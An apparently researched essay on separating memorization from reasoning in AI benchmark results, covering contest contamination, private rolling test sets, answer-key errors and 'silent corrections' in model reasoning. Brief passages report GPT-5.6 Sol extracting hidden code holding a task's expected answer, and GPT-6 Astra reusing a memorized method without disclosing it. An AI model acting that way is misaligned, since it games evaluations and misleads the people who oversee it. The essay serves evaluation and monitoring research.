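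Even with identical entrants, the line is only right if the same things are hard for people and models, and often they aren't. One problem on the 2025 AIME was to count the whole-number points within a certain range that satisfy an equation. The equation splits into two simpler ones with 51 and 67 solutions, and many students answered 118 because they counted the point (0, 0) twice. The leading models all correctly answered 117. Another problem on the exam has a short geometric solution, but the models that solved it worked through a long calculation. As Lemmata points out, patience and care are a large part of what the AIME tests. Longer calculations in one year's exam may therefore lower students' scores much more than models'.

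The 2025 IMO gives an example in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) lists a US team coach's difficulty ratings for that year's problems, which ranged from 5 for Problem 1 to 50 for the hardest. Problem 3 was rated 25. In the tests by Balunovic and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.0 out of 7 points on Problem 1 and 5.0 on Problem 3. Problem 1 has a short solution for anyone who can picture what happens when a line is removed from a triangle of points. Epoch AI suspects that models lack this spatial intuition, because the systems that did solve the problem needed paragraphs of algebra for that step.

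Such ratings are still useful because they let researchers match individual problems instead of whole exams, which helps with the IMO because its difficulty varies from year to year. It usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 five were rated 25 or less and the sixth was rated 50. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved all but the one rated 50. The year before, Google's AlphaProof had solved only four problems, but one of them was rated 40. Comparing only the number of problems solved would therefore be misleading, because the 2025 systems solved more problems but none as hard as AlphaProof's hardest.

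### The dispute over the 2024 and 2025 AIME

Shojaee and colleagues compared thinking models with their non-thinking counterparts (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek R1 with V3), giving both kinds the same total number of tokens. The non-thinking models write shorter solutions, so they could make more attempts, and the researchers measured how often at least one attempt succeeded. On MATH-500, a selection of older problems, both kinds did about equally well. The thinking models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME.

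Shojaee and colleagues offered two explanations. Newer exams may be more complex, so that thinking helps more on them, or they may be less contaminated. Contamination could produce this pattern if an ordinary model can recall an old answer in one of its many attempts but has to work out a new one. To choose between the explanations, the researchers looked at human results. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but models did worse on it. The researchers took this as a possible sign of contamination. They turned to puzzles because they could not control the difficulty of contest problems.

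In February 2025, Lemmata interpreted the first results differently. The post found that models did about as well in 2025 as in 2024 and concluded that this eased some concerns about contamination. It covers only the 15 problems in the first half of the exam and mainly discusses o1 and o3-mini. The MathArena team came to a similar view that month, and Balunovic and colleagues still count among their achievements being the first to show that reasoning models' results on old contests carry over to new ones.

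These findings conflict less than they appear to. Good models solved many new problems, so most of their success on older contests can't have come from memory of those contests. But equal scores in both years don't show that memory added nothing. If the 2025 exam was easier, as the human results suggest, a model with no memory of the 2024 exam should have scored higher in 2025, so equal scores would fit a capable model that had some help from memory in 2024. The 2025 problems that had older versions online would also have reduced memory's advantage on the 2024 exam, as would any 2025 problems in the training data of models released after the contest.

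Scores don't show how recall affected the written reasoning. A model that copies remembered solutions without error gets the same score as one that attaches remembered answers to faulty working, but only the second produces silent corrections.

### When the sources differ as well as the dates

Comparing one contest with its next edition at least keeps the format the same. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) instead compared old and new discussions from different websites. It has 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 long online discussions, for example about where an argument changes direction or how the replies to a comment divide. To check for memorization, Liu and colleagues compared accuracy on Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 with accuracy on threads from the first three months of 2026 on Hacker News, a forum mostly about technology.

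The 18 models averaged 43.6% on the old threads and 44.9% on the new ones. Liu and colleagues see no sign that memorization played a major role, though they accept that the comparison can't rule it out.

The two groups of threads differ in more than age. On average, the longest chain of replies in a Stack Exchange thread is two comments deep, compared with almost 13 on Hacker News. The old threads are mostly about science and other expert subjects, while almost half of the new ones are about computing. Scores also vary with the kind of question. Models averaged 59.8% on questions about the meaning of a single comment and 38.6% on questions that compare separate branches of a discussion. If one group's share of single-comment questions were ten points higher, and its share of branch comparisons ten points lower, its average would rise by about two points. This is more than the whole difference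 between the old and new groups' scores, so a difference in the mix of questions could easily hide a modest advantage from memory.

Memory also helps little on this test, because the model receives the full discussion and the questions are new. The lack of a gap is therefore weak evidence about other tests built from old web pages.

### Writing new problems to match the old ones

Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) used Chinese riddles called *xiehouyu* to test whether models reason or recall memorized answers. Their paper, *Reasoning or Memorization*, shares its title with the 2025 study of Qwen's mathematics scores. A *xiehouyu* is a saying in two parts. The speaker gives the first part, and the listener works out the second, often through a pun. For example, "Confucius moves house" leads to "nothing but books", which means that someone keeps losing, because the words for "book" and "lose" are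 both pronounced *shū*.

The researchers took 900 sayings that work as riddles from a dictionary, and seven linguistics students wrote new ones based on puns. Three of the researchers then removed the new ones that didn't work, which left 243. More than 100 native speakers chose the meaning of each riddle from four options and rated how familiar it was. They were right 71.5% of the time on old punning riddles they didn't know well and 68.6% of the time on the new ones, which suggests that the new riddles were only slightly harder.

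| Group | Old, unfamiliar riddles | New riddles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5% | 68.6% | 2.9 |
| Six leading Chinese models | 90.6% | 67.0% | 23.6 |
| Six leading US models | 82.7% | 77.5% | 5.1 |

The difference in difficulty is far too small to explain the Chinese models' gap, assuming that models and people find the same riddles hard. The US models support that assumption, because they should also have had a large gap if the new riddles were especially hard for language models. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because Chinese developers train on more Chinese text, which contains more of the rare sayings. They note that the two groups of models also differ in size and openness, so the amount of Chinese text may not be the only cause.

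They call the gap a lower bound on memorization, since a model may have memorized the old riddles and also be able to solve new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.4% on the old riddles and 92.6% on the new ones. It may have solved both sets by reasoning, or it may have remembered every old riddle that it got right. The students also based 256 of their 312 drafts for the new riddles on existing sayings and reused the puns, so a model that remembered the original could find the new one easier.

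The Chinese models also wrote about 41% more text on the new riddles than on the unfamiliar old ones, whereas the US models wrote only 2% more. In a study of how models reason, recall can shorten a model's solutions and raise its scores on old problems. Matching old and new problems by that model's solution lengths or scores would therefore pair difficult old problems that it remembers with easy new ones. Researchers should instead match problems by the results of people or other models that haven't seen either set.

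Matched problems are harder to write in mathematics than with riddles. A riddle writer can reuse a pun in a new scene, but a mathematics problem with the same structure as an old one may be nearly a duplicate of it. Researchers also need human test-takers to establish how difficult the new problems are, and for olympiad problems they must find enough people who can solve them.

### Subtracting the change in an earlier model

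A model can play the part that the native speakers played in the riddle study, if it is old enough that both sets of problems were new to it. Any change in this reference model's behaviour between the old and new problems must then come from the problems or from chance. Subtracting it from the change in the model under study leaves an estimate of the effect of recall:

effect of recall = (old rate − new rate for the model under study) − (old rate − new rate for the reference model).

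Economists call this approach difference-in-differences. The rates in this example are invented.

| Silent corrections among correct answers | Old problems | New problems | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under study | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| Reference model | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 |

The reference model can't have remembered any of the problems, so its one-point fall reflects a difference between the two sets. If that difference affects the model under study equally, it accounts for one point of that model's two-point fall, and recall accounts for the other. Without the reference model, a researcher might have attributed both points to recall.

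The calculation is reliable only if the new problems affect both models in the same way, and it can be badly wrong when the models' rates are far apart. Suppose the reference model's rate had fallen from 0.6% to 0.2%. Subtraction would leave 1.6 points for recall. But both models' rates would have fallen by two-thirds, which is what we'd expect if the new problems reduced every model's rate by the same proportion and recall played no part. Researchers should compare the drops both by subtraction and by proportion, and treat the result as unsettled if the two methods disagree. The methods are less likely to disagree if the two models have similar rates on the new problems.

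The subtraction also fails if the reference model has seen the old problems, because the effect of its recall is then subtracted as if it were difficulty. Many well-known test sets can't be used for this reason. No capable language model is older than the Stack Exchange threads in *LongSocialBench*, and any model older than GSM8K or MATH would solve too few of the problems to be useful. A reference model for the 2024 and 2025 editions of HMMT would have to predate February 2024. According to Balunovic and colleagues, models released before September 2024 solved less than 10% of the 30 problems in the 2025 edition. Such a model would solve only the easiest problems, so its correct answers couldn't show how difficulty affects the others.

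Better reference models exist for more recent contests. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, before that year's AIME, and R1 writes out its full chain of thought. It was also strong enough to solve most of the old Putnam problems. R1 could be the reference for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, whose weights came out in April 2026. The old set would be the contests of 2025, and the new set would be contests held after v4-Pro's release. Harder problems may still affect the two models differently, even though they have the same developer, because the newer model makes fewer mistakes and its training may have included more problems in the style of a particular contest.

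The method needs a larger sample because each of the four rates adds its own uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point effect in the example, a study would need about 6,100 independent correct answers in each of the four groups, more than any set of contests can supply. The method is more realistic for common behaviours. If an illogical shortcut occurs in about a fifth of solutions, 500 correct answers per group would be enough to detect an effect of ten points. If both models attempt the same problems, some of the variation between problems cancels out and the study can be a little smaller.

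### When the best models hardly make mistakes

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that by May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on that year's AIME and HMMT and 98% on the US olympiad. The best model available before the 2025 US olympiad had scored just under 5% on it. On the 2025 Putnam, graded by the official jury, a DeepSeek model with software that helped it refine its proofs scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human entrants.

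The IMO followed in July 2026. Models from two Chinese companies received full marks, as AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reported. They were dots-note-3.0, from the social media company RedNote, and Huawei's Celia. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, compares dots-note-3.0's 42 points with the 35 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored in 2025. Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI also earned 42 points when an American investor gave them the problems, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Human results suggest that an easier exam was not the main reason for the improvement, since seven of the 666 contestants got full marks in 2026, compared with five in 2025.

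A test is saturated when the best models make almost no errors on it. Its scores can then no longer show whether a model is recalling answers. A model that gets 97% on a new exam can score at most three points higher on an old one, even if it has memorized the old one. The scores also can't show whether the two exams were equally hard, because a strong model gets nearly everything right on both.

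For a study of error correction, the greater problem is that the model may make too few errors to study. GPT-5.5's score on the AIME and HMMT corresponds to about two wrong answers on 63 problems. A thinking model may still make many mistakes and fix them before it answers, but many of the strongest models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit those corrections. If a model's visible solutions contain no errors, finding no silent corrections is not evidence either way about whether it would correct an error silently.

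The one benefit of saturation is that removing solutions with wrong answers hardly distorts the sample, because there are very few of them.

Researchers can get more errors by studying weaker models. On the final-answer problems in *Beyond Benchmarks*, the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and Step 3.5 Flash averaged 72.5% and 66.1%. But the results may not apply to the strongest models, which people most want to monitor. A weaker model may also have memorized less. In the riddle study, the older Qwen2.5 models had an average gap of only three points, although the smallest were close to guessing and could hardly have shown a larger one. If recall causes silent corrections mainly in models that have memorized a lot, a study of small models could miss the effect.

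Harder problems keep the strong models in the study but create other difficulties. MathArena's Apex set consists of 12 problems from 2025 contests that every model in a preliminary test failed to solve, though the best score on it had reached 80% by May 2026. This selection produces plenty of errors, but it also removes any problem whose answer one of the preliminary models remembered, so the set is poorly suited to measuring recall in those models. An old set for comparison would have to go through the same selection, using models that hadn't seen its problems. Problems from research papers also lack results from human entrants to show how hard they are.

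Another option is to keep the strong model and the contest problems but turn off the model's thinking. The model then makes more mistakes but still has everything it memorized, and its reasoning appears in the visible reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, took far more shortcuts on the old Putnam problems without thinking than with it. The results would apply only to the model run without thinking, since a model without room to check its work may leave out corrections it would otherwise write down.

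## Private test sets that are renewed

Once the solution to a contest problem is online, the next generation of models may learn it, so a researcher who repeats a study on each generation needs new problems every time. Each generation is then tested on different problems, and a change in the results may come from the problems instead of the models.

### How soon a test expires

A test can go out of date before its makers have written up the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had found. In the human method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026 and was not in the training data of the first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time for experiments and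 no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, adjusted for how much the method slowed training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

Before the write-up was finished, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. It never mentioned SDPO, but it built its method from a partial copy of SDPO and searched for that name in the code it had received. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorization. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought that models were getting better at inventing methods.

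But knowing the method wasn't enough to match its results. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the result still fell short of the original. Adding a run like this to an expired test is useful because it shows how much an older model gains from knowing the answer.

Using new problems every time avoids recall but makes models hard to compare. First Proof, for example, uses ten new research problems in each batch. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that OpenAI's model had solved seven of the ten, two more than its predecessor had solved in June. If the two models were equally good and the two batches equally hard, there would be a 65% chance of a difference at least that large, by Fisher's exact test. The batches may not have been equally hard, since the October problems could have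 proofs of up to 12 pages and the June problems only eight. OpenAI's model probably improved, but we can't tell by how much from these two scores.

### How a rolling private test set works

A rolling private test set keeps its problems secret so that they stay new for longer, and replaces them gradually so that consecutive versions can be compared. Its organizers have to do the following:

1. Commission problems or collect them from unpublished work, and have the contributors agree to keep them private.
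2. Have somebody other than the contributor check each answer.
3. Search for near-duplicates and for published results that give the answer away.
4. Store the problems and answers where no model can reach them.
5. Test all models under the same conditions, and save their full output along with the model versions and dates.
6. Retire problems that have leaked, contain mistakes or have become too easy, and publish them if possible.
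7. Add new problems, keep some old ones as a link, and give the new version a number.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first three steps. Contributors were asked not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that promised not to keep the text. They also could not do paid work for AI companies from March to September. The contributors first tried their problems on several models and found two unsuitable. One reduced immediately to a published result, and for the other, a model's search found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. An expert then refereed each human solution.

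Even a problem that passes these checks may be closely related to published work. One of the ten came from Richard Schwartz, a mathematician who had published a proof about paper Möbius bands in 2025. Schwartz reworded the problem so that nobody could apply the published theorem directly. Three AI systems still solved it by adapting the published proof to the new setting. Several solutions followed the earlier paper's phrasing line by line and reused its labels without citing it. The systems could download papers, so they may have read the proof during the test instead of remembering it. In a study of silent corrections, a model could get the corrected value by reading or remembering a related proof, even if the problem itself had never been public.

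Storing the answers safely matters because models sometimes look for them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to a task. If the answer key is on the machine where the model runs its programs, a correct answer that follows a wrong reasoning step may have come from the key.

Publishing retired problems lets outsiders check them, but it also gives developers practice material. The spillover that Spiesberger and colleagues found within a single test suggests that training on the published problems of a rolling set could help models with the secret ones. Researchers who reuse published problems must also stop models from looking up the solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a 2026 study that reused First Proof's material, blocked GitHub and the First Proof website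 and checked which sites its AI systems had visited. These measures don't prevent a model from recalling a solution from its training data.

Each new version also needs its own checks. *PHYRD* (2026), a physics test with dated additions from new research, calls for checking the theory, the reference solutions and the scoring rules at every update, and for keeping records of each version so that people can trace old results.

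### Linking one version to the next

Suppose a test has 100 problems and model A solves 60 of them. The organizers keep 20 problems, 12 of which A solved, to link the old version of the test to the new one, and they replace the other 80. Model B comes out later and takes the new version.

| Problems | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 linking problems | 12 (60%) | 15 (75%) |
| 80 new problems | not tested | 48 (60%) |

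These results could mean that B is 15 percentage points better than A and that the new problems are harder than the linking ones. Recall could also explain them. B would get the same results if it were no better than A, the new problems were no harder, and it remembered the answers to three linking problems.

A difference of three problems could also be due to chance. If the two models' answers were independent, chance alone could shift the difference between their scores on 20 problems by about 30 percentage points in either direction. Using the same problems for both models reduces this margin somewhat. With 80 linking problems, the margin would be about 15 points, but only 20 problems in each version would be new, and the other 80 would have had two chances to leak. The organizers therefore have to trade the precision of the link between versions against the secrecy of the problems. They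 can limit exposure by using each linking problem in only two consecutive versions.

Testing model A on the new problems too would often settle the question. Its training ended before they existed, so it can't have memorized them. If A also solves 48 of the 80, the new problems are about as hard for it as the old ones were, and B is no better on problems that neither model was trained on. B's three extra answers on the linking problems are then probably recall or luck. This test works even if all the old problems have become public, but model A has to remain available, which is certain only for open-weight models because developers can withdraw closed ones.

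*Beyond Benchmarks* uses statistics to fill in missing results instead of running every model on every test. Its method belongs to item response theory, which estimates a model's ability and the difficulty of each test together. In the simplest version, the chance that a model with ability *θ* solves a problem of difficulty *b* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

A model whose ability is one unit above a problem's difficulty will solve the problem 73% of the time. The formula assumes that a problem is equally hard for all models of the same ability, which isn't true if one of them remembers the answer.

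Researchers can use linking to compare the difficulty of two versions of a test or models' error rates on them, but not rates of silent correction. Silent corrections are so rare that a model's answers to 20 linking problems would probably contain none.

### The developer sees the questions

Many of the strongest models run only on computers their developers control. To test one, a researcher has to send it the problem, and the developer then has a copy.

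Before publishing the first batch of ten questions in *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried many of them on Google's and OpenAI's models. They turned off the setting that allows developers to train on chats, but Google still kept the text for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. They read the terms as allowing OpenAI to keep a chat longer if it removed the link to the user, and Google to keep one for up to three years if a person had reviewed it. There is no sign that either company misused the questions, and neither received the organizers' answers.

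For the second batch, the contributors used a zero-data-retention service, which promises not to store what users send. This is safer, but an outsider can't check that the provider keeps its promise. Using such a service also limits the choice of models. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so the contributors couldn't try their problems on it. First Proof tested it a month later, when a leak would have mattered less because all the problems were about to become public.

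Researchers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so the problems never reach the developer. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) included a system whose team ran its own copy of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. All of the system's submissions contained major errors, so for problems at this level, the safest arrangement was available only with a model too weak to solve them. The arrangement would work very well for a study of silent corrections on easier problems, because the researcher could also see the full chain of thought.

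A sealed environment stops AI systems from looking up answers during a test. In *TheoPhysEval*, a test of theoretical physics, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran AI systems in sandboxes without internet access, except for calls to the company that hosted the model. The problems still went to the developers, however. To keep the problems secret as well, the model's weights would have to be inside the sandbox.

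### Five ways to keep a test private

LiveBench, which covers coding, data analysis and mathematics among other subjects, regularly adds new questions and delays the release of the latest ones. FrontierMath contains several hundred hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps private, apart from 12 published examples. OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI keeps a holdout set whose solutions it does not share. ARC Prize, which tests models on puzzles whose rules they must work out, uses a semi-private set for hosted models and a private set for contest entries that run without internet access.

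| Scheme | Who sees the problems | Who sees the model's reasoning | When the problems change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | The organizers, then everyone after a delay | The organizers | At regular updates |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, and OpenAI in part | Epoch AI, when it runs the test | Occasionally |
| ARC Prize, semi-private | The organizers | The organizers | With new editions |
| ARC Prize, private | The organizers | The organizers at most | With new editions |
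| First Proof | Contributors, organizers and referees, then everyone | Everyone, in published logs | Completely, in every batch |

In every scheme except ARC Prize's private set, the developers of hosted models receive the problems during the test. The organizers see only the reasoning that a model returns, and many closed models return only a summary.

FrontierMath can test successive models on many of the same problems, which makes their scores easier to compare but exposes the problems to more models. First Proof instead publishes everything within two weeks of testing, so it does not have to protect the problems after that. But its batches have no problems in common, which makes scores from different batches harder to compare. Its next batch is due in January 2027.

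First Proof adopted this design after trying a more open one. In February 2026, the organizers published the ten questions with encrypted answers and released the key a week later. Anyone could then check that the answers had existed from the start and hadn't changed after the models' attempts came in. Encrypting the answers did not protect the questions, which the organizers knew they could not use again.

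The first batch also couldn't show how participants had produced their solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten problems by an internal model, which outsiders couldn't run. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the solutions the organizers received were nearly impossible to check, and it could be hard to tell how much help people had given the AI. From the second batch on, the organizers ran all the tests themselves and had referees grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

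### Secrecy and its costs

Balunovic and colleagues, who rely on public contests instead, object that outsiders can't verify results on a private test. They have no way to find out if a problem is ambiguous or its answer is wrong. Releasing retired problems helps, as long as the organizers release all of them or a random selection, since they could otherwise hold back the bad ones. Anyone can then repeat the test on models whose weights were fixed before the release.

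Some developers may also have more access to a private test set than others. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath includes solutions, so it matters more than the brief exposure of a problem in a prompt. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that the problems are also suitable for reinforcement learning. Access doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch AI can look for signs of training by comparing the scores of OpenAI's models on the shared problems and on the holdout. For this comparison to work, the two sets would have to be equally hard, and a small holdout would reveal only a large advantage.

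OpenAI's access has not kept it ahead. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest group, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may still have benefited from the access, since nobody knows what it would have scored without it. A secret test can still become too easy, as the best Claude score on that group shows by rising from below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026 to 88% for Claude Fable 5.

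Private tests also take a lot of money and expert time. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from dozens of fields, offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors. By contrast, Balunovic and colleagues spent about $2,000 on model fees to test more than 50 models on contest problems that other people had written. First Proof's third batch needed 30 expert reviewers for two days, in addition to the mathematicians who supplied the problems. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

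Such costs can make organizers dependent on the companies they test. First Proof accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had systems tested in the third batch. It says the donations come without conditions and pay only for scientific and outreach work. Anonymous grading and public logs help outsiders check whether the donations led to better marks.

Unsolved problems don't need to be kept secret, because there is no answer to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 public problems that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and four other systems solved none. This is a good test of whether AI can do new mathematics, but two successes would leave researchers studying how models reason with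 very few successful proofs to examine. Lean also rejects any proof with an invalid step, so illogical shortcuts and silent corrections could appear only in the model's notes.

### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished physics problems from experts, each with an answer that was hard to guess and easy to check. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web search available. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but after consulting the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted those the models had chosen.

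These errors might have gone unnoticed if the researchers had tested only weaker models. One weaker system solved 21 of the problems, and a few correct answers marked wrong would hardly have stood out among its 29 failures. Looking for disagreements with a strong model is an easy way to find mistakes in an answer key, but it misses any mistake that the model and the expert share. Shared mistakes are a real possibility here because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. Those experts may also have exposed some problems to a developer before the test.

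An incorrect key is especially harmful in a study of silent corrections. Suppose the key to the pen problem gives 71 instead of the correct 69. If a model writes 86 in one step and silently changes it to 84 in the next, it will reach 69, and the researchers will discard its solution as wrong. If a model carries the 86 through, it will reach 71, and the researchers will count its solution as correct even though it never fixed the error. A second person should therefore solve every problem without seeing the key, and the researchers should check the intermediate values as well as the final answer.

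Many of the experts had created their problems by changing the parameters of a calculation from one of their recent papers. A model can't have memorized the new answer, but the method and some intermediate results may still be in print. Most of the systems did almost as well without web search as with it, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. For this kind of problem, the researcher should record which values appear in the original paper. If a silent correction restores one of them, the model may have recalled it.

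The 50 problems are now public, so they can no longer serve as a control for models trained after October 2026.

### What a study of reasoning has to keep

A study of how models reason needs the full chain of thought, the visible solution and the output of any programs the model ran, while a score requires only the final answers. Researchers should save all of this during the test, because the developer may later withdraw the model. Saved reasoning also lets researchers switch to a different judge later, as Arcuschin and colleagues did in their study of shortcuts.

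Researchers who are allowed to read a model's reasoning aren't always allowed to publish it. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, which ordinary users can't see. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Such restrictions would seriously limit a study of silent corrections, because readers need to see the steps. If they read only that "the model corrected a negative price" in the banana problem, they wouldn't know that DeepSeek V3 had announced the change.

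Before testing began, First Proof required every system in the second batch to log its input, output and reasoning, and required the systems' makers to let it publish all the logs and code. Readers can therefore check what the referees reported. Referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but skipped over the hardest ones, sometimes claiming that they followed from "standard arguments". These passages, which can't be identified from the problems' scores alone, would be a good place to look for illogical shortcuts.

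Even a short excerpt can reveal a problem from a private set that is still in use. The two lines that show the silent correction in the pen problem contain all of the problem's numbers and most of its story. Researchers should therefore agree with the organizers in advance that they may quote a certain number of problems, and that those problems will leave the set when the paper comes out.

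## Checks that do not depend on dates

Researchers can also test for recall on problems that have been public for years. They can plant an error in a model's reasoning, change the problem, or check whether the model can recite it. These checks matter most when there are too few new problems for a comparison, as with the 825 possible silent corrections in GSM8K, MATH and MMLU.

### Planting an error

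A researcher who plants an error in a model's solution doesn't have to wait for a natural one or rely on a judge to find it. Yee, Li and colleagues did this in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B solve school word problems and kept only solutions that were correct throughout. They then changed one number in a solution, usually by 1 to 3, removed everything after it and let the model continue. They checked by hand that the change would produce a wrong answer if the model carried it through.

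Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful when the model's text identifies the mistake and corrects it, and unfaithful when the model reaches the right answer without any text that identifies an error. They sorted the responses by hand because they couldn't build an accurate automatic labeller.

The size of the error affected the two kinds of recovery differently. All three models recovered more often from an error of 101 than from an error of 1. But with the larger error, GPT-4 made more faithful recoveries and fewer silent ones, while most of the increase for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 came from silent recoveries. Yee and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce the two kinds.

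They also varied the position of the error for GPT-4, which recovered most often when the correct number had already appeared in the question or earlier in the working. Some silent corrections may therefore be copied from earlier text. For example, if a model writes that Mira gives away 16 pens and then subtracts 15, it may have taken the 15 from the question. A study of silent corrections should exclude such copying errors and focus on miscalculations like 7 × 12 = 86, where the correct value doesn't appear anywhere in the text.

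All the problems came from public collections older than the models, so recall could have supplied the right numbers.

### Errors planted in thinking models

Phan and colleagues planted errors in the reasoning of thinking models and tried to rule out recall. They used Qwen3-4B and three models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. GPT-5 wrote the start of the reasoning, stopping just after a wrong calculation. The model under test then finished the reasoning and wrote its answer.

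In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text gave 3 + 4 as 6. R1-32B carried the error through its thinking, which ended with 10 eggs sold for $20. Its answer used 3 + 4 = 7 and correctly gave nine eggs sold for $18, with no mention of the $20.

The table shows how often a model answered correctly after its thinking ended in a wrong result. The last three columns give the checks for rival explanations.

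| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K with new numbers and stories | GSM8K, question hidden | GSM8K, answer must refer to the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% |

On MATH-500, the range for the R1 models was 41% to 59%. They openly corrected a planted error in under 6% of GSM8K cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. Qwen3-4B's silent rate on MATH-500 is uncertain because the paper gives both 10.8% and 5.8%.

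Phan and colleagues infer that the models hardly ever correct their own mistakes in this way, because they did so in under 2% of solutions without planted errors. But that rate is a share of all solutions, and the R1 models' natural thinking on GSM8K was mostly right, which left little to recover from. With a planted error, nearly all of their thinking was wrong. For R1-8B on GSM8K, 1.9% of natural solutions had wrong thinking and a right answer, and 15.6% had both wrong, so about 11% of the solutions with wrong thinking still reached the right answer. Across the four models, this share ranges from 5% to 11%, which is still far below most of the rates for planted errors.

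These figures also miss many silent corrections, because thinking counts as wrong only if its conclusion is wrong. If a model wrote 86 in its thinking, silently changed it to 84 and reached the correct answer, 69, its thinking would count as correct.

### Did the models remember the answers?

To test for recall, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each GSM8K test problem with new numbers, names and settings but the same sequence of steps. For example, a problem about Janet's ducks became one about Carlos's orchard. Carlos picks 30 oranges, keeps six, makes juice from eight and sells the rest for $1 each, which earns him $16.

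If the models had recovered mainly by remembering answers, the recovery rate should have fallen sharply on the rewritten problems. A remembered solution to the duck problem, for example, contains an 18 but nothing that would give a model Carlos's 16. The rate rose for the two smaller models and fell by about six and two percentage points for the larger ones, which is good evidence that recall of the original answers was not the main cause of the recoveries.

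Recall could still have made a small contribution. Qwen3-4B's rate more than doubled on the rewritten problems, so they must have differed from the originals in some way besides being new. GPT-5's instructions called for reasoning that was easy to follow, which may have made some problems easier. That could hide an effect of recall as large as a few points. Phan and colleagues also rewrote only GSM8K, so the check doesn't cover the harder problems in MATH-500.

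### Did they solve the problem again?

Phan and colleagues rejected the idea that the models had solved the problem from scratch in the answer, because the models still recovered both when the question was hidden and when the answer had to begin with "Based on my thinking above".

The printed examples don't support that conclusion well. With the question hidden, the faulty reasoning still includes the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the price of $2. These details are enough to solve the problem, and the model works through it from the beginning in its answer. It does the same after the words "Based on my thinking above", although its result contradicts that thinking.

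The recovery rates are also consistent with the models re-solving the problems. The fixed opening cut R1-8B's rate on GSM8K from 55% to 32%, and R1-32B's on MATH-500 from 54% to 32%. If the opening made the models rely more on their thinking, they may have made many of the original recoveries by not relying on it. In a further test, Phan and colleagues ended the thinking right after the planted error, which left R1-32B only a false start to work from. It recovered in 80% of GSM8K cases.

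Some evidence from models' activations suggests that they detect errors. Phan and colleagues averaged a model's activations while it wrote answers that recovered from an error, then subtracted the average for ordinary answers. Adding the result to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. But a model that detects an error can respond by solving the problem again. In the duck example, the answer doesn't acknowledge the correction, but it does show the calculation behind it, 3 + 4 = 7.

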